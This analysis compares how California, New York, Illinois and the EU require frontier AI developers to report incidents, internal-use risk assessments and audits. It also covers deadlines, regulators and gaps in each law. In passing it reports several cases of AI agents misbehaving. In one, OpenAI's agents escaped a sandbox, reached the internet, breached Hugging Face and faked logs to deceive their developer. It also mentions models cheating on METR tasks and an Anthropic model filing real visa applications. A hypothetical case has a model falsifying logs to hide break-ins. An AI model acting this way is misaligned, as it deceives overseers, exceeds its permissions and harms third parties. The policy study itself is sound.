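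Snow's answer works well for the categories that require harm, but it is less convincing for deception, which has no damage threshold. He was also speaking 16 days before METR and OpenAI published their findings. If he was relying on the public evidence of early August, he had good reason to doubt that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The faked logs are a reason to reconsider the question, and OES does not appear to have said whether it has.

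The spokesperson's reply is correct, but the breach raised a narrower question because the developer's own models carried out the attack on Hugging Face. If criminals stole a developer's payroll records, that would also be a cybersecurity incident involving an AI company, and nobody suggests that SB 53 should cover it.

Other parts of the act offer some support to both sides. The Legislature found that timely reports let the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models that may threaten the public, a description that fits the breach fairly well. It also directed that the act be "liberally construed". Another finding links incident reporting to the effects of models after deployment, and the main model in the breach had never been deployed. That finding is weak evidence, however, because the form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal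 use. A liberal reading could help settle a vague term such as "deceptive techniques", but it could not remove the injury requirement from the categories that have one.

If the breach was reportable, OpenAI's deadline had probably passed before Snow spoke. The company linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and fifteen days from then is 4 August. The deadline was arguably much earlier. OpenAI says that one of its internal teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. The act does not specify whether a company "discovers" an incident when one team sees it or when someone senior understands it. It also does not specify whether the period starts when the event happens or when the company realises that the event meets the definition.

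The Attorney General, not OES, enforces the act, and a court would decide what it means. In November the Attorney General sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. OES's statement may still influence companies, because a developer with a similar breach next year could cite it when deciding not to report.

The state lost little information here, since OpenAI voluntarily published far more than the form requires. The gap matters more when a company discloses nothing. In early September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which its agents had hijacked a German website. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the public has learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the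 companies that rogue agents breached. KQED pointed out in July that other developers might have had similar incidents without revealing them.

### Lowering the threshold

Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody gets hurt. They would also widen the duty to cover information likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced capability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Reports would no longer depend on deception, though deception would still be enough to trigger one. They think the definition can be wide because each report is so short, and they would keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

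GovAI's brief proposes extending reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but did not, and notes that experts had not agreed on what an AI "incident" is. What OpenAI's team saw in late May is a better example of a near miss than the breach itself, which harmed another company. If someone at OpenAI had recognised what it was, a 15-day duty to report near misses could have brought it to the state's attention by mid-June, about a month before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

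Anthropic supplied another example in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. The table compares how the present law and the wider duty would treat these events. The answers are judgments based on the public facts, and the first event is hypothetical.

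| Event | SB 53 as it stands | Arnold and Llerena's wider duty |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights and injure nobody | Not reportable | Reportable |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet without permission during training | Doubtful | Reportable |
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Arguable | Reportable |
| Anthropic's model submits real visa applications | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable |

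The main drawback of a wider duty is the number of reports it would produce. Arnold and Llerena mention METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and a developer may run thousands of such tasks in a day. If every attempt to get round a restriction counted as a near miss, OES would receive more reports than it could read and could easily overlook the serious ones. A workable rule would need a minimum level of seriousness, such as a model reaching a system that its developer had tried to keep it out of. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices that California has to make early.

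A wider reporting duty would also give companies more reason to look less hard for problems. GovAI's brief proposes pilot safe harbours to encourage early reports. Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and combine some of their reports. That would work for common failures but less well for a rare and serious one, because officials would want to know which model was involved and whether it was still running.

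Legislators will probably have to revise any definition they choose, because an event that is surprising this year may be routine by the next. Arnold and Llerena therefore want a regulator to have limited power to make rules about what companies report. OES has no express power to refine the definition of a critical safety incident, and the Department of Technology's annual review deals only with which models and companies the act covers. The drawback of rulemaking is that companies' obligations could change without a vote in the Legislature, which is presumably why Arnold and Llerena want the power to be narrow.

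OES has one relevant rulemaking power, which could reduce the number of incident reports it receives. It may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer could then comply with the federal standard instead, even if that standard did not require any report to California. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. If this leads to a document that OES can designate, federal officials might receive the reports while OES received only a company's declaration that it was following the federal rules.

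### How soon, and how much

A wider definition would bring in more reports but wouldn't make them more informative. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the breach that SB 53's form would leave unanswered. Some are about how worrying the models' behaviour was: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how their safeguards differed from those on public models. Others include how long OpenAI took to detect the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. Officials would also want to know whether any harm was continuing and when OpenAI planned to resume testing.

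Companies cannot answer all of this while an attack is under way. Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where rapid reporting would interfere with the response, companies send a simple notice first and a fuller report once they have dealt with the incident or when officials ask for one. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, could have fairly relaxed deadlines. OpenAI's timetable supports reporting in two stages. It published a short statement the day after it discovered the link to Hugging Face, but its technical report took another five weeks. The drawbacks are that companies would have to file twice and some early notices would turn out to be wrong or unimportant.

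The recommendations Governor Newsom released on 18 November would cut the 15-day reporting period to 48 hours and expand the range of incidents that companies must report, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Under that deadline, OpenAI would have had until 22 July to report, and its public statement on 21 July shows that it could have sent a brief notice in time. Requiring a complete account within 48 hours would be much harder to meet and would take time from the people trying to contain the incident. The shorter deadline would also achieve little without the wider definition, because OES would still regard a breach like this one as outside the law.

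### Amendments beyond reporting

OpenAI asked for a stronger law on 21 August, having lobbied against SB 53 the year before. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for serious events such as breaking into computer systems. It also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Monitoring would help because a company cannot report what it has failed to notice, whatever the reporting deadline. OpenAI's experience between May and July is a good argument for requiring monitoring.

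A monitoring duty would also demand far more from developers than filling in a form. OpenAI says that its own new safeguards took "substantial engineering work", delayed its research and use a meaningful amount of computing power. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established companies by burdening smaller rivals, though he accepted that they might still be necessary. OpenAI made a similar argument about smaller companies when it opposed state requirements in 2025. Legislators could partly address this objection by limiting the duty to large frontier developers.

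Newsom's recommendations go further than OpenAI's request. The state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor's office in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model during a critical incident, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final act does not require this. The shutdown power would make prompt reports more valuable because officials could act on what they learned, but it would also give companies a stronger reason to argue that an incident did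 not have to be reported.

No legislator appears to have introduced a bill to amend SB 53's incident provisions by early December 2026. Newsom signed two related bills in the autumn, SB 813 and AB 1405, but they deal with independent verification organisations and AI auditors. Legislators can propose new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, has urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026). OES will therefore almost certainly have to prepare its first annual report under the existing definition.

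## New York's supervising office and Illinois's audits

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's text. Unlike California, New York has a dedicated office that can make rules about what companies report, and Illinois will require a yearly audit by an outside party. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the Illinois audits start a year later.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with one that closely follows SB 53. It has the same thresholds for computing and revenue, the same definition of catastrophic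 risk and the same four kinds of critical safety incident.

### What companies must send to New York

In both New York and California, large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. New York's codified duty, in the State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), allows another schedule only if the company requests one and the office agrees. In California, a company that wanted to report once a year would only have to inform the state.

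Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. The period can start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that give it a reasonable belief that one has. The second starting point should make it harder for a company to gain time by delaying a decision on whether an event qualifies. However, the act does not specify which starting point applies when they fall on different days. It also does not specify whether a company has learned something when only one of its teams knows, which was the difficulty with OpenAI's discoveries between May and July. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

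New York's office may pass both the internal-use summaries and the incident reports to other government bodies, and it must consider sending both to the state's Attorney General. California requires its officials to weigh the risks to trade secrets and security, while New York leaves this to the office's discretion. The New York text doesn't limit the recipients to bodies within the state, so federal security officials could receive a summary.

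The provision that keeps the summaries from the public appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from New York's public-records law, but the duty to make them is in section 1422. The text of California's law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, shows that its exemption refers to the section on published frameworks and transparency reports. In California, that section also contains the internal-use duty. New York's drafters apparently moved the duty but kept the old reference. A journalist could argue that the summaries are therefore open to the public. A court would probably disagree, because the act also requires the office to set up a way for companies to file them "confidentially", but the legislature could remove the doubt by correcting the section number.

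Both New York and California may let a developer meet a designated federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own. Unlike California, New York requires a developer that does so to send the state copies of its federal reports when it submits them. If both states designated the White House's planned reporting process as such a standard, New York would still receive the reports even if California did not.

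### The office and its money

The act places the office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Hochul has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. DFS has experience writing and enforcing technical rules for companies. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes DFS as a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and suggests that it may seek a similar role in AI.

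Large frontier developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The registration form, which the act calls a disclosure statement, names the company, its offices in the state, its main owners and three people who can receive official inquiries. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires companies to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner.

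DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that register. The list will also help California, where legislators could not find out in August which companies were complying with SB 53. The two states use the same thresholds, so a company on New York's list almost certainly must also send California internal-use summaries, though the list won't show whether it has sent them.

Registered companies also pay for their own supervision. DFS divides the cost of administering the act among them "pro rata", though the act does not specify whether shares depend on revenue, computing or something else. The state budget sets aside $10.4 million to implement the act, according to a Ukrainian news report, Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. If ten companies split a bill of that size equally, each would pay about $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

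After a hearing, DIGIT can itself impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to register. That comes to $365,000 a year, probably less than the company's share of the costs, so the daily penalty alone is a weak reason to register. The Attorney General has to sue to obtain the larger penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They cover missing or inadequate filings, unreported incidents, misleading statements and breaches of a company's own safety framework. As in California, only large developers face these larger penalties.

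In September, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time employee, according to local radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, and the state planned to add others to the DFS staff already working on the law. In November, the state opened its registration portal and launched a research centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in funding. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. A state spokesperson would not explain how New York would act against companies that did not register. The Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and DFS has issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for the internal-use summaries, according to National Law Review's *New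 York RAISE Act* (2026).

### What rules could fix

New York's act shares much of the vagueness of California's, but New York has given its supervising office, DIGIT, the power to clarify the law. The New York State Senate's *Section 1429 Rulemaking authority* (2026) lets DIGIT adopt regulations to implement the act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

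The internal-use summary would benefit most. DIGIT could require companies to list every frontier model they used internally during the quarter, along with the assessments they made of each, who did them and what the results were. It could define internal use to include testing, as well as staff use of released models with weaker safeguards. It could also require a company that made no assessment to say so, so an official who received nothing would know that the company had missed a filing.

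Such a rule would reduce the advantage of assessing less, because a company that held an hour-long meeting instead of testing its model would have to describe the meeting. It is less clear that the office could make the company run tests, because its additional powers concern reporting and publication, and the act leaves the content of each safety framework largely to the developer.

After an incident, DIGIT could ask for much more than the short initial form. Section 1429 specifically mentions information from after a critical safety incident, so a rule could require a second report answering the questions Arnold and Llerena raised about the Hugging Face breach, such as how the company detected the event. They argue that rulemaking would also help companies by telling them what they have to do, but is not enough. Officials often learn which details they need only after a serious incident,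 so they also need powers to investigate. The RAISE Act requires companies to name someone to receive inquiries but does not expressly require that person to answer them.

DIGIT has less freedom to change which incidents companies must report. It could explain what counts as a deceptive technique, or how to judge whether an event shows increased catastrophic risk. It could not remove the injury requirement from the categories on stolen weights and loss of control, because the legislature wrote that requirement into the definition. DIGIT might instead use its power to seek additional information to require separate reports of near misses. A company could object that the act lets DIGIT "consider" such requirements but does not expressly let it impose them, and that the penalties apply only to documents the act itself requires. The stronger reading is that the legislature would not have put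 additional requirements in a section on rulemaking unless it expected DIGIT to adopt some, but nobody has tested this in court.

Because DIGIT has set quarterly deadlines, companies know when New York expects the first summary, whereas in California they still have to guess. But DIGIT appears to have relied on guidance so far, which is easier to challenge than a regulation. It also still has to decide what a summary must contain, which is harder than setting deadlines.

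### Illinois's confidential filings

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the act as substantially modelled on California's and New York's laws.

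Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, companies send internal-use summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency) every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The wording leaves unclear whether the Agency must agree to the schedule itself or only to later updates. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the Agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Illinois omits New York's alternative starting point, the company's formal determination that an incident occurred, so a company cannot claim that the period began only then.

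The internal-use summaries seem to be due from 2027, because the subsection that requires them sets no later date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the safety framework and the audit among the duties that start on 1 January 2028. For a year, Illinois would receive summaries of companies' assessments without requiring the frameworks that are supposed to guide them. This should make little practical difference, because the same companies will generally need frameworks for California and New York.

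Illinois also requires large developers to register, pay a share of the state's costs and renew their statements every year. The penalties match New York's. But unlike New York's law, the act has no section on rulemaking, so the Agency, like California's OES, will have to work with an undefined "summary".

### Information that stays in Illinois

The Agency and the Attorney General must restrict the internal-use summaries to personnel with "a specific need to know". This wording makes clear that the Attorney General's staff may see them, which is uncertain in California. The act lets both offices send critical safety incident reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it gives no such permission for the summaries.

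Illinois legislators probably made this omission deliberately. New York had already passed a law that allowed its office to share summaries, and Illinois adopted other features of that law, including registration and the 72-hour deadline. A cautious state lawyer would notice that the legislature authorised one kind of sharing but not the other, even though one could argue that a federal official may have a specific need to know and that the act does not expressly forbid sharing.

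Arnold and Llerena object that information about internal models is much less useful if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". They argue that most of the cost comes from assessing the model and writing the report, while the benefit depends on whether the report reaches someone who can act on it. For threats to national security, they expect that to be the federal government, which led the response to Anthropic's Mythos model.

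Suppose a summary showed that an unreleased model could find and exploit weaknesses in software that power companies use. The Agency could not easily share the summary with federal cybersecurity officials unless the model had also caused a critical safety incident. The state would be relying on someone else to warn the federal government. The developer could do so itself, or one of its employees could, since the act protects staff who report a specific and substantial danger.

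One argument for the restriction is that a company that sells to the federal government, or is in a dispute with it, might write less frankly if it expected federal officials to read every summary. Illinois could meet this concern by allowing disclosure only for serious threats and only to security agencies, so the concern does not justify leaving out the power to disclose altogether.

New York's law reduces the practical harm. A company covered in both states will probably send each much the same summary, and DIGIT can forward its copy to the federal government. The information would then fail to reach the federal government only if DIGIT did not recognise its importance or the company had told Illinois something it had not told New York.

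### The annual audit

From 2028, Illinois will require each large frontier developer to have an independent third party audit its compliance every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is broadly right, but the auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework, not whether its models are safe.

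The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the results. The auditor must show that it is competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The state does not approve or license auditors, and the act does not require companies to change auditors after a set number of years. An auditor that hopes to be hired again next year therefore has some reason to be lenient.

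Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but there is much less agreement about how to audit a company's protection against catastrophic AI risk. The first auditors will therefore have to work out much of the method themselves.

The audit covers section 10 of the act, which includes the safety framework, the public transparency reports, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in section 15, so the auditor does not directly check whether the company reported every critical safety incident. The auditor can examine this indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company must follow its framework.

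Auditors have a right to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. This access could make the internal-use summaries considerably more reliable. Officials in California and Illinois see only the summaries, but an auditor checking whether a summary was misleading would have good grounds to ask for the assessment behind it, and could then find any worrying test results the company had left out.

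The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These precautions are sensible for material that could help someone steal a model, but they could slow the audit considerably. The act refers to "materials" and gives the auditor no express right to test a model or interview staff, so an auditor might be able to confirm that a company ran its promised sabotage tests but not repeat them.

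In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the authority to make the framework work. A company that had promised only "a proportionate review" could still pass by holding an hour-long meeting. But the auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it examined, so a careful reader might notice how little there was to check.

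Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General. If either asks to see the report, the company must give access, but again "with redactions". The full version stays with the company, which must keep it for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

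This arrangement is unusual because it gives the state no more information than it gives the public. The act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps through a lawsuit or because a company volunteered it. They could have required companies to provide a full copy and protected it with the same exemption.

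Companies may remove only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and they must generally describe and justify what they remove. Even a heavily redacted report should show whether the auditor found that the company had sent its internal-use summaries, information that Californians did not get from the August hearing.

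The first reports may take some time to appear. A company must retain an auditor annually from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, but the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The framework duty starts on the same day, so an auditor who began immediately would have almost no compliance record to examine.

Two California laws signed in September 2026, SB 813 on independent verification organisations and AB 1405 on AI auditors, may help to establish who is qualified to check a developer, but neither appears to require frontier developers to hire anyone. The Paypers' comparison of the states in November mentioned an audit requirement only in Illinois, and Newsom's recommendations that month treated independent testing as a future change. The California laws might still help Illinois, which requires auditors to be competent but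 has no procedure for judging their competence. An auditor could offer credentials recognised in California as evidence.

### One quarter in three states

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states. To illustrate the paperwork in the first quarter of 2027, suppose a large frontier developer files its summaries at the end of each calendar quarter where it can choose the schedule. At 9 a.m. on Monday 8 February, its staff discover that an unreleased model has been falsifying its activity logs to hide attempts to break into other systems. The company accepts that this is a critical safety incident, and nobody is in immediate danger.

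| Filing | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | DIGIT, by 1 January | The Agency, by 1 January |
| Incident report | OES, by 23 February | DIGIT, by 9 a.m. on 11 February | The Agency and the Attorney General, by 9 a.m. on 11 February |
| Internal-use summary | OES, on 31 March | DIGIT, by the quarterly deadline in DFS guidance | The Agency, on 31 March |

A company could use one incident report for all three states, since their forms require the same four items. It would have to send the report to four offices and meet the 72-hour deadline. California's extra 12 days would be useful only for adding detail, which the company could also give the other states in an amended report.

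A single internal-use summary could also serve for all three laws, since they describe it in almost the same words. Delaney and colleagues designed their reporting format so that one document could satisfy California, New York and the European Union. In this example, the summary should also cover any assessment the company made of the risk revealed by the falsified logs. Officials would then receive a fuller account about seven weeks after the first brief notice.

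Registration is harder to combine. New York and Illinois ask for nearly the same information, but each prescribes its own form and requires the company's office addresses in that state. The company would prepare two registration forms, one incident report and one summary, and make as many as nine separate deliveries. If it also released a model that quarter, one public transparency report would be enough for all three states, as long as the risk summaries were in the machine-readable format Illinois requires.

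A single summary for all three states will remain easy to write only while none of them specifies its contents. If DIGIT adopts detailed requirements, the company could send the New York version to every state, giving California and Illinois more than their laws require. It could instead send those two states a shorter version to disclose less, but its lawyers would have to make sure the omissions did not make that version misleading.

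## The European Union's Model Reports and incident reports

The European Union's rules produce a much fuller document than any of the state laws. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice gives the AI Office a Model Report on each new model, with test results, samples of the model's output and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the report is not due until the model goes on the market, and lawyers and officials disagree about whether EU law covers a model that a company uses only internally.

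### What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, which broadly means companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. Its strictest duties concern models with **systemic risk**, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that is specific to the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act sets no revenue threshold.

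The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only five to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier for companies to contest the presumption.

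Every provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will;
- evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack;
- keep technical documentation and supply it when the AI Office asks.

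Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notification can reach Brussels before the model exists. After that, the Act does not require a provider to send anything unless there is a serious incident or the AI Office asks. It does not mention a Model Report or set a number of days for reporting an incident.

Those details come from the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which turns the Act's broad duties into ten commitments with deadlines and lists of contents. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has complied with the Act. By the same logic, a signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has not automatically broken the law, though it may have to show that it complied in some other way.

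The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48. In July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter.

A company that has not signed the Code must show the Commission that it has adequate alternative means of compliance. It does not have to write a Model Report in the Code's format, but it must still assess the same risks and be able to prove that it did. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* interprets the first questions as a sign that the AI Office expects providers to have either signed by now or found another way to comply with the Code's three chapters. A non-signatory will probably get more questions, because the AI Office will start with less information about it.

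### One model under the Code

Suppose a signatory is developing its first model with systemic risk. On 1 March 2027 it realises that its planned training run will exceed 10^25 operations. Staff start using the model internally on 1 June, and the company releases it on 1 September. The table shows the latest dates that the Act and the Code would allow.

| Date | What happens | What the AI Office receives |
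|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Deadline for notification | Notice that the model will pass the threshold |
| 12 April | Company must have approved its safety framework | Nothing yet |
| 19 April | Deadline for submitting the framework | Full framework, without redactions |
| 1 June | Internal use begins | Nothing |
| 1 September | Release | Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 September | End of the permitted delay | Full Model Report, if the company sent an interim one |
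| 1 March 2028 | Six months after the report | Updated Model Report |

The company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the framework. The framework describes how the company will assess risks, what level of risk it will accept and which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached, an estimate that none of the state laws requires.

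During development, the company must run quick tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and justifies in the framework. It could choose the start of internal use as one of them, but the results would not go to the AI Office at that stage, and the company has to complete a full risk assessment only before release. In this example, officials know for more than five months that the model is coming but do not see a report on its risks until the day the public can use it. A California summary covering the quarter to 30 June could have described any assessment of internal use two months earlier.

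The Code lets a company deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the general risk landscape. Because the interim report does not have to include the test results, officials could spend the first three weeks after release with the company's conclusion but without most of the evidence for it.

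After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. Examples include new tools that make the model more capable, a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model, and better testing methods that cast doubt on earlier results. If the company itself changes the model, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. It then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the updated report, so the public may get the new version before the office sees the report.

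A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update for a model that has not changed, or if it will release a more capable one within a month. The duty covers only the most capable models "available on the market", so the Code does not require a six-monthly report on a much stronger model that the company uses only internally.

### Lighter treatment for similar models

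Companies often release smaller or cheaper versions of models they have already assessed. The Code reduces the work for a model that is **similarly safe or safer** than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well, and it can assume it does if it built the model itself.

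The new model qualifies for a particular risk if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant simple benchmarks, and no other known difference would materially increase the risk. The company then does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also no longer has to provide the six-monthly updates. It must still submit a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies.

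This is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests, but the Code also lets companies disregard minor capability increases that do not materially increase the risk. A model that qualifies can later become a reference model itself. A company could therefore release a series of models, each slightly more capable than the last, and reach one considerably more capable than the original without ever using an outside evaluator. The AI Office could notice this by comparing each new model with the first in the series instead of the one before it.

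### The case for accepting the risk

The Code lists the contents of a Model Report over several pages, whereas California asks only for "a summary". A signatory must describe the model and how people use it, report its evaluations and safeguards, attach any reports by outside evaluators, and explain anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape, such as a training method that other developers could copy.

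The most important part is the Code's "reasons for proceeding", where the company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The company must also describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

The company decides what "acceptable" means. It sets measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, for each of four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. At least one tier must be beyond the model's present abilities. The company must then leave a safety margin in case its tests underestimated the model, the model improves or the safeguards fail.

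For example, a company might decide that a model reaches its highest cyber tier if it succeeds in half of a set of simulated attacks. Its new model succeeds in 30 percent. If better instructions and tools raised an earlier model's score by 15 points after release, the company should assume that the new model might reach 45 percent, five points below the threshold. The company would have to explain in its Model Report why that margin is enough. It could also state there that its justification would fail if anyone got the model to score above 40 percent, and a score of 41 percent would then be grounds for updating the report.

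This report includes the company's reasoning, so a reader can disagree with it. An official might think that half is too high a threshold, that the simulated attacks are too easy, or that five points is too narrow a margin. A California official who received only the conclusion that existing safeguards were adequate would have much less to question. However, the Code does not specify what level of risk is too high, so AI Office officials who disagree with a company's tiers have to argue that the tiers are inappropriate for the risk.

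The Code also gives officials some raw evidence. For each relevant evaluation, the company must describe the method and results, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples help officials understand what a test involved but are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model tried to cheat in one run in 100, five samples would include an example only about 5 percent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 300 would raise the chance to about 95 percent. The company must also include runs that materially affect its understanding of a risk, although this helps only if its staff noticed them.

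Model Reports must describe how the company itself has used the model, including to develop, supervise or test other models, and must cover versions it uses internally as well as those it sells. They must also explain in general terms how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. An AI Office official could therefore learn from a report on a released model that the company is using AI to build something much more capable. The official would learn about the company's past use only after it had happened, but the plans could give some warning about the next model.

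Signatories submit Model Reports unredacted unless a national security law that applies to them requires redactions. This exception could matter for American companies, because results about nuclear or biological weapons may be classified. Signatories must also publish a summarised version of the report when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### Incident deadlines

The Act defines a **serious incident** as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague and that industry has complained about the resulting confusion.

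The Code sets signatories a reporting deadline for each type of harm. Each deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only suspects a reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
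| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as it does to report a cyberattack, presumably because an attack may still be spreading, while it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death. Unlike California's law, the Code also covers thefts of model weights that injure nobody.

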